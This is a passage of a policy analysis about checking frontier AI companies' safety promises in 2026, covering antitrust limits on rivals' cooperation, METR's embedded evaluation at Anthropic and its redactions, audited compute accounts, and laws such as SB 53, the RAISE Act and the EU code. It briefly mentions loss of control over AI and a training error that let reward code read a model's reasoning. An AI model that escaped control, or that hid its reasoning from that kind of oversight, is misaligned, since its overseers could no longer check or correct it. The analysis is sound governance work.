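Lawyers and lawmakers have proposed several remedies. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The authorities had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request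 for an exemption "a ruse".

A bipartisan bill introduced by four members of Congress in July 2026 would protect cooperation on listed dangers, including weapons, theft by certain countries and loss of control over AI. It would also cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any such delay and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. People who helped to shape the bill argue in Just Security that these conditions would make abuse highly unlikely. Even if the bill passed, it would only allow rivals to exchange information, and a company could still leave the forbidden experiment off its list.

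For commercial and legal reasons, people who design such agreements usually propose a neutral third party that sees the records and tells rivals only whether each company complied. Publishing averages would work poorly in such a small industry. If two companies learn that the average share they spend on safety is 8%, the one that spends 6% knows that the other spends 10%. Felstead discusses a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor. The auditor tests models for dangerous abilities, and one company's failed test can trigger pauses at the others. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but warns that it could still work as a joint limit on output.

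### What rivals agreed in 2026

The clearest cooperation between AI companies in 2026 was against competitors copying their models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and uses them to train a similar model. Even this cooperation was narrow. Meserole testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation, because of antitrust law, and had not discussed how to counter it.

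Sharing warnings about distillation is also weak evidence that the companies could keep a promise of restraint. Each company protects its own product by taking part and gives up almost nothing, so it has little temptation to cheat.

On 12 September the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Neither rival immediately commented, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) mentions no terms for this work. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that the companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. These reports do not establish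 that the companies have agreed on how fast any of them may develop AI.

Two separate promises came out of that week. Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The common standards and speed limits that Amodei had asked for remained proposals. The sequence is still some evidence against the sceptic, because one company moved first and a rival copied it without a contract, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

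OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary, so a signatory that suspects another of breaking them has no obvious way to make it comply.

Pachocki's proposal comes closest to the shared rule that rivals would need. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have "shared safety bars", and he wants commitments like OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks to become "widely mandated" conditions for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these conditions. With a common bar, a company could stop when its model reached an agreed level of danger, without having to guess whether a rival was being careful enough.

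Pachocki does not say where the shared bars should be, which companies should adopt them or by when. Until somebody settles this, each company decides for itself when to slow down and when to resume. He also describes a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, which is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. He warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness, but a company that wanted to pass a bar early could cite it, and rivals would have trouble telling whether the company was sincere.

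## Outside evaluators and audited accounts of computing use

A company that will not show its records to a rival may still show them to an outsider who agrees to keep the details secret. Two versions of this idea gained support in 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access to a company similar to that of an employee. A verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, is a regular account, checked by an outside auditor, of what a company used its compute for.

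### Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned. The assessment covers how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. Some faults show up only in training. For example, a technical error let the reward code read a Claude model's reasoning, which an evaluator with access to the training records might have discovered but would have had little chance of finding by testing the finished model.

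The promise to admit outside evaluators is also voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it as it withdrew its automatic pause. But it is much easier to check than most of the others, because the evaluators know whether the company is keeping it. If their access stops, they find out the same day and can say so publicly unless a contract forbids it. The promise's weak point is the vague term "employee-like", since the head of pretraining sees far more than a recruiter and both are employees.

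In late November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. By then METR had published the results of eleven weeks inside the company, which ended on 29 October. METR's work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's September essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so it did not result from the promise in that essay. It was also narrower than what Amodei described, dealing mainly with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

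OpenAI followed Anthropic in part, letting in its first outside assessors in November on terms that NPR described as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. According to Amodei, September's voluntary White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so those companies have some practice working with evaluators. But a pilot is a much smaller commitment than a permanent team, because a company can decline to repeat it.

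### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen members of staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR described the access as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It included measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

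Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, has clear instructions and an answer that someone can score.

The published evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

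That interval does not include uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A figure of 1.3 would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it used to make in about 16 months, and a figure of 3 would mean as much as it used to make in three years.

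AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complicated real-world work.

Inside access affected the estimate. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading and raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. An outsider could have come close to METR's number using public data, but would have had much less reason to believe it.

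METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. But it was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

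(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In this model, progress speeds up tenfold if labour and compute both grow tenfold, but only about 3.5 times if labour alone does. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, since Anthropic may have added it because AI had made its researchers more productive. The rest depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic used, and when.

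### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR writes at the start of the report that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover.

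The missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and has not seen the full version. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but not which obstacles it looked for.

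Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since data on which training methods improved fastest would be useful to any rival, and speeding up rivals would defeat the purpose of a report about dangerously fast AI development. But the public cannot check whether every redaction fits that description.

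In November, a committee of the British parliament asked for the basis of the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

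The secrecy would be easier to accept if a second reader had seen all the evidence. Anthropic's commercial reason is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it in confidence to a legislature or another evaluator, since neither would use it to train a model. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should want to see the full report, and he supports a proposal to subpoena it.

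Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR to interpret ambiguous data well, not only to report figures accurately.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish a stronger conclusion than its own public one, but how much depends on whether the conclusion hurt the company. Amodei was campaigning for laws to slow AI development, and a finding that AI development had sped up helps his case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and some investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic would have deserved more credit for letting METR report that its weights were badly guarded.

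### One risk report in two versions

METR also read a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August, which let METR compare what the company told the public with what it wrote for a smaller audience.

In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), it had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. In the private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

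The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, which was 0.03 below two, but a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that seems right, because the uncertainty was many times larger than 0.03.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when its capabilities progress reaches, or is about to reach, twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

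In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already had. The two positions are closer than they sound, because METR's range goes down to 1.3 and the framework compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, which may have been higher than the average METR used.

A "factor of two" can also describe quite different things, as Cotra's attempt to work out the effect on individual researchers shows:

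1. A model's overall ability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
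3. The easy discoveries go first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

This roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. A company could truthfully report a twofold or tenfold speed-up for the same year, depending on whether it measured its models or its researchers. An evaluator who can see how the company calculated the figure is well placed to object if the measure changes from one report to the next.

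### How a compute account would work

Tadepalli's objection would be easier to judge if Anthropic regularly published how much compute its research used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies do this, with outside auditors checking the figures and ideally with government support. Lifland describes the proposal as a first step towards slowing AI development and says he has medium confidence in his arguments.

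A company would start by logging every computing job it runs. The log needs to record which chips the job used and for how long, which team started it, which model it involved, and whether it changed that model's weights or only ran the model.

The company then converts the hours to a common unit, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. The table shows a made-up company whose new chips are three times as fast as its old ones. One hour on an old chip counts as one unit.

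| Use | Hours on new chips (millions) | Hours on old chips (millions) | Units (millions) | Share of hours | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 21 | 1 | 64 | 50% | 64% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9% | 4% |
| Serving customers | 5 | 4 | 19 | 20% | 19% |
| Everything else | 2 | 7 | 13 | 20% | 13% |

Without the conversion, this company would report 9% for other R&D instead of 4%, only because it gives those researchers its oldest chips. The Superalignment team was reportedly given older chips too. No conversion rate is perfect, because a new chip might be four times as fast as an old one at training but only twice as fast at answering customers, so a company should choose the rate before it knows which one would make its figures look best.

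Sorting the jobs into categories is harder, because one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. A company could publish its sorting rules and keep them the same in every account, so that it couldn't raise its safety share by relabelling old jobs. Even crude categories can let outsiders put an upper limit on that share. If all the safety jobs are in the second row, the company in the table uses at most 4% of its compute, or about 6% of its R&D compute, on safety. Anthropic's estimate for itself for one week in July was also about 6% of R&D compute.

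The company then publishes the shares, and an auditor checks them. Lifland sees publication as desirable but less essential than the audit, since a regulator could enforce a limit using unpublished figures. But if the company made its promise to the public, the public still could not check it without seeing the figures.

### What the auditor has to establish

Lifland divides the audit into two parts. The auditor has to establish that the compute they can see was used as the company says, and that the company is not using any compute they cannot see.

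To check what share of a company's compute went to safety, an auditor can sample its compute use and trace each sampled unit to the code and the people responsible. Sampling units of compute is better than sampling jobs because a huge training run is then more likely to be checked than a five-minute test. If the true safety share is 4%, a random sample of 1,000 units will usually give an estimate within about 1.2 percentage points of that figure. This assumes that the auditor judges every job correctly, and a company has most reason to argue over the borderline cases. The auditor can at least publish how many jobs were disputed and what the share would be if the company lost every dispute.

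For the second part, the auditor needs a complete list of the company's chips. Purchase records, cloud contracts, electricity bills and visits to data centres can help, and chip sellers and cloud companies can confirm some of the figures independently. Even a complete list might not show all the compute behind the company's research. Lifland points out that a model serving outside customers could be doing AI research that gets back to the company, and that a company could use a competitor's model for its own research.

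These weaknesses limit how accurate an account can be. If even a strong audit left an error equal to 6% of a company's compute, the table's 64% for capabilities R&D could be anywhere from 58% to 70%, which is still most of the compute. But the same error would be very large relative to the 4% for other R&D, which could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

A hidden project could also do serious work with six per cent of a company's computing. On Epoch AI's figures, that share would have been about 0.11 gigawatts at OpenAI at the end of 2025, more than half of the company's total capacity two years earlier.

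### Safety resources

These arrangements are most useful for checking compute pledges. If OpenAI had published an audited account every quarter from July 2023, with a category for safety research, outsiders could have noticed within months that the share was far below a fifth. A rough figure would have been enough, because an error of six percentage points might have made a true share of 2% appear as 8%, still far below 20%. The account would not have shown which of the four readings of the pledge OpenAI intended, but it would have forced the company to discuss the question while the team still existed.

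Evaluators could add what the account leaves out, such as how much compute the safety researchers asked for and did not get. They could also ask staff how they spend their time, and might learn, for example, that a team of 40 spends half its time preparing a product for launch. The company could let the evaluators publish the totals without revealing any experiment. METR's assessment covered headcount, but its purpose was to explain the speed of research, not to test a promise about safety staff.

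### Research a company has forsworn

Audited accounts of computing use are more useful for checking a promise not to pursue a line of research when that research needs a lot of computing. A training run that fills a data centre for weeks would be hard to leave out of an audited account. If two rivals agreed not to start such runs, regular accounts could raise the chance of catching a cheat well above the level each needs to rely on the other, at least if both are fairly patient.

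Quarterly accounts could also miss a short pause. An eleven-day pause, like OpenAI's in September 2026, takes up only about 12% of a quarter. If the company used the idle chips for other research, the account might show no change in computing used for R&D. Outsiders would need daily figures for the kind of training that had stopped.

Lifland also warns about pauses that stop only training. If a company delays a big training run while its researchers keep finding better methods, the unused improvements accumulate. They could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, and a thief could steal them before then. An account that listed research compute separately would show that research had not slowed, even though the company had kept its word about training.

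A company's promise to stop until its safeguards are ready needs to be checked with both an audited account of computing use and outside evaluators. Lifland notes that somebody has to verify that none of the company's data centres is running the forbidden job, and the account is the way to check this. Evaluators need to test whether the safeguards are ready.

Neither outside evaluators nor audited accounts of computing use can reliably detect small experiments. The automated safety research project that Anthropic described in April cost about $18,000 in computing. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, an account would have to be accurate to about two parts in a million to reveal an experiment that cheap. Evaluators have a somewhat better chance because employees may tell them about it. But if 20 people in a company of 4,000 know about a secret project, an evaluator who interviews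 15 employees at random has only about a 7% chance of interviewing one of them.

A permanent team should do better than that, since employees who want to talk can approach it. But SB 53 probably hasn't convinced them that doing so is safe, and OpenAI's dismissal of the employee who was its contact with METR won't have reassured them. Agreeing in advance on written rules for what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides.

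### Weight security

An account of computing use provides almost no evidence about whether anyone has stolen a model's weights, since copying a file takes hardly any computing. It might help catch a thief who ran the stolen model on the company's own chips, but a careful thief would avoid this by running it elsewhere.

With the right access, evaluators could also count the people who can reach the weights, review the results of attacks by hired testers, and check whether staff bypass the controls that the company describes in public. These checks would expose a company that had promised strict access limits and then quietly relaxed them. But METR's expertise is mainly in testing AI systems, and the study of Anthropic was not a security audit. A good verdict from evaluators, like one from hired testers, would not rule out theft by a hostile state. The public would still know much more than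 it does now, because someone competent would have checked the company's security and been satisfied.

### Independence, confidentiality and cost

One worry is that companies choose their evaluators and can dismiss them. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful but generous to the companies, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot replace a strict one with a more lenient one. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may soften criticism to be invited back, perhaps without realising it.

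METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it did get free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Its record is better evidence of independence than its funding is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Three months later, Anthropic still gave METR extensive access, so this one company has not so far excluded METR for criticising it publicly. A law could make the arrangement more secure by letting a regulator choose the evaluators, and Amodei's outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators.

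Companies can object that every outsider they admit is another possible leak. RAND's experts worried about insiders, and an evaluator with an employee's access would be one. But much of the work doesn't require access to the weights, and METR did eleven weeks of useful work without unrestricted access to unreleased models. Accounts of computing use need to reveal even less. A rival would learn something from seeing a company move a tenth of its chips into research, but much less than from a list of experiments, and publishing the accounts a few months late would make them less useful to rivals still.

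The more serious difficulty with confidentiality, which METR ran into, is that the evidence most worth checking may also be the most valuable to competitors. The company has a conflict of interest when it decides what to remove. Anthropic and METR could let a third person, acceptable to both, rule on each redaction. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would know that someone other than Anthropic had agreed it was too sensitive to publish.

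Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. Keeping a team of that size at each of five companies all year would take only 12 or 13 people, though the teams would have to be considerably larger to cover security and staffing as well as the speed of research. Keeping compute accounts could be more work, because Anthropic has said that it does not routinely assess its compute by workload. But it did produce a rough figure for safety work in July, so at least some workloads are already labelled. Companies that spend billions on chips can afford both outside evaluators and compute accounts. It may be harder to find enough people who understand how frontier companies train their models and who don't already work for one.

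## Laws that attach a cost to false statements

A law can regulate a company's hidden practices without making them public. It can require the company to state what it does, punish false statements, and let an official inspect the company's records.

Suppose a company has to tell a regulator how many employees can copy the weights of its best model, and it answers 50, without naming them. If an inspector then finds that the true number is 400, the company pays a fine. If the company had no duty to answer, it could have said nothing. If there were no fine or no inspector, it could have made up a number and expected to get away with it. As of late 2026, American law mostly requires statements and punishes false ones, and does much less to provide for inspection.

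### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders. But each company chooses its own practices and has to describe only how it "approaches" the subject, so a fairly general account might satisfy the law.

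SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about following their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

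SB 53 lets a company redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the removed information for five years, so an attorney general who sues can demand it. But SB 53 does not let officials inspect companies routinely. The attorney general can subpoena records under other state law, which is useful only once someone has a reason to look.

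Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the law's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That seems generous, since the state mostly receives what companies send it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

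California's law is weakest on the theft of weights. A company must report a theft within 15 days, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied a model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it to the state. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for good faith.

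SB 53 does not mention compute or staff for safety research. If a company wrote into its framework that a fifth of its compute goes to safety, it would have to comply, but the law does not require it to make such a commitment. The same is true of promises not to pursue a line of research. A promise to pause would bind the company until it changed its framework, which it can do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

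New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, copies most of SB 53, including the narrow definition of a reportable theft. It is stricter in a few places: companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, they must report incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a second violation can reach $3 million. The maximum penalties were ten times higher before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

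The RAISE Act also creates an office inside New York's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements by rule. The office could perhaps ask companies for their safety headcount or an account of their compute, if it decided that the figures would promote safety and transparency. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

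### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can show compliance by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

The code requires more on weight security than either state law does. A signatory must name the kinds of attacker it means to stop, including insiders, and adopt measures that meet this goal. It must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

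The code is also the only one of the three texts to mention resources. It requires managers to make sure that the people responsible for a model's risks have appropriate staff, money and computing power. "Appropriate" is about as vague as "sufficient resources" in the Seoul commitments. The duty concerns the risks of the company's own models, so it might not help a team like Superalignment, which studied how to control systems that did not exist yet.

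| Promise | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Company must publish its practices and follow them | Same, described "in detail" | Company must set a security goal and meet it |
| Compute for safety | Only if the company puts it in its framework | Same, unless the new office asks for more | "Appropriate" computing power for those managing risk |
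| Safety staff | Only if the company puts it in its framework | Same, unless the new office asks for more | "Appropriate" staff for those managing risk |
| Research not done | Only if the framework rules it out | Same | No further work on a model whose risks the company itself judges unacceptable |

Europe is well ahead on inspection. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a company and get access to its models to test them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers. Most of what companies submit goes only to the Commission's AI Office, so European officials may know whether a company guards its weights properly, but the public can't check.

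### What the fines would deter

A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute might report every quarter that 20% of it goes to safety research when the true share is 2%. The false reports would let it use $1.8 billion of compute for something else. If a court counted each of the year's four reports as a separate violation, the company would owe at most $4 million in California, about 0.2% of the value of that compute, and $10 million in New York. If its turnover were $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

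The American fines are therefore too small to deter a company that is willing to lie about a large sum. They may still matter to the lawyers and executives who have to approve the statement, and a court's finding that the company had lied about safety would probably harm the company more than the fine would. But these effects also depend on somebody discovering the lie.

The best-known allegation under SB 53 required no inside information. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant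 to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

Before SB 53, people could only have argued about whether OpenAI had followed its own policy. Now an official can take the question to court. But the case also shows how much a company can gain from an unclear sentence in its policy.

No fine under SB 53 or the European rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. Ziosi and colleagues write that California is still making choices "at the beginning of implementation". From January 2027 the state will publish yearly anonymised reports on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general, so readers may not learn which company broke its promises.

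### Pledges as consumer deception

Older laws against deception also apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC can demand documents when it investigates, but no company has to make a statement about safety resources.

Claims about security fit this test best. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants in a call decrypt it, while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine but had to accept regular outside assessments of its security. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, though it can for breaking the settlement. If an AI company told business customers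 that only a few employees had access to its weights when hundreds did, the FTC could bring a similar case.

OpenAI's 20% pledge does not easily meet the test. Few people can have subscribed to ChatGPT because of a research team's compute budget, so it would be hard to prove that the pledge was material. A broken promise also usually counts as a false statement only if the company did not mean to keep it when making it. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the team was short of compute from the start. An early shortage would be some evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, but bad planning could also explain it.

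A statement about the present is easier to challenge than a promise about the future. A company that says "we will spend a fifth of our compute on safety" may be sincere and still fail to do it, but "we spend a fifth" is already true or false when the company says it, provided people agree on what counts as safety.

### Misstatements to investors

Investors have stronger remedies than consumers. American law forbids a company to deceive people who buy its shares, privately or on a stock market, about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. In most fraud cases, the investor must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. When a company first sells shares to the public, however, buyers can sue it over an important misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files for the sale, without showing either.

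Securities fraud law can cover statements that a company did not address to investors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers had used to get into government networks. A judge threw out most of the case but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, which described strong password rules and access controls that the SEC said did not exist. An AI company's description of how it guards its weights is a similar statement. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, however, so even a claim that a judge allows can end because officials decide not to pursue it.

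Courts usually dismiss investors' complaints about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on them. Shareholders who sue a company over a promise of "sufficient resources" for safety are therefore unlikely to win.

In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf noted, and in early November it was describing its risks to prospective investors. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute a single pool that it plans and assesses as a whole. The filing does not promise any portion of that compute to safety, so it contains no such commitment that investors could hold the company to.

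Anthropic did tell the prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The word "may" could matter because in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning of possible privacy problems when it had already found one. Investors could make a similar complaint if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, as Cotra thinks, but the evidence was uncertain enough for the company to defend using the word.

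An important false claim in a registration statement could lead to damages far larger than any fine under SB 53. If investors bought $40 billion of shares and the price fell 5% because of the misstatement, they could claim about $2 billion. Companies therefore have a strong reason to be accurate about safety in documents for investors, or to leave the subject out where the law allows.

### Bills before Congress

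By early December 2026, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models. Their inspection provisions differ mainly in who would carry out the inspections.

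The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and it went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. Trahan's revised version still relies on independent organisations to check companies but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte does not formally sponsor it.

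Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would also use independent organisations, but companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September that Congress should require independent monitors inside every AI company, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he called the idea one of the most promising.

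The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public deployment, so a company could no longer keep a dangerous model to itself without an official knowing. The regulator could also make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. That could turn a promise to hold back into a legal duty, with an inspector on site. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs wants to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", and the bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

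The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, specifically requires companies to report how much compute or how many people they give to safety research. However, a regulator that could limit the inputs to development would need to know a good deal about compute.

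Some outside checking may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

In his November essay, Amodei listed five principles for legislation. The first is a duty to assess risks. The second is testing with audits and the third is embedded evaluators, both of which are forms of inspection. He also wants to keep existing liability, so that a company that obeys the new rules could still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but argues that liability is not enough on its own because companies' incentives aren't aligned with the public's.

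Anthropic had made a more detailed proposal in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A company would describe its security programme publicly in general terms, give the details to a government agency on request, and test its own defences regularly. This would suit weight security well, because the agency could check the details without revealing them to potential thieves. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk reports. Penalties would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The proposal's main points do not include a duty to report how much compute or how many staff a company devotes to safety.

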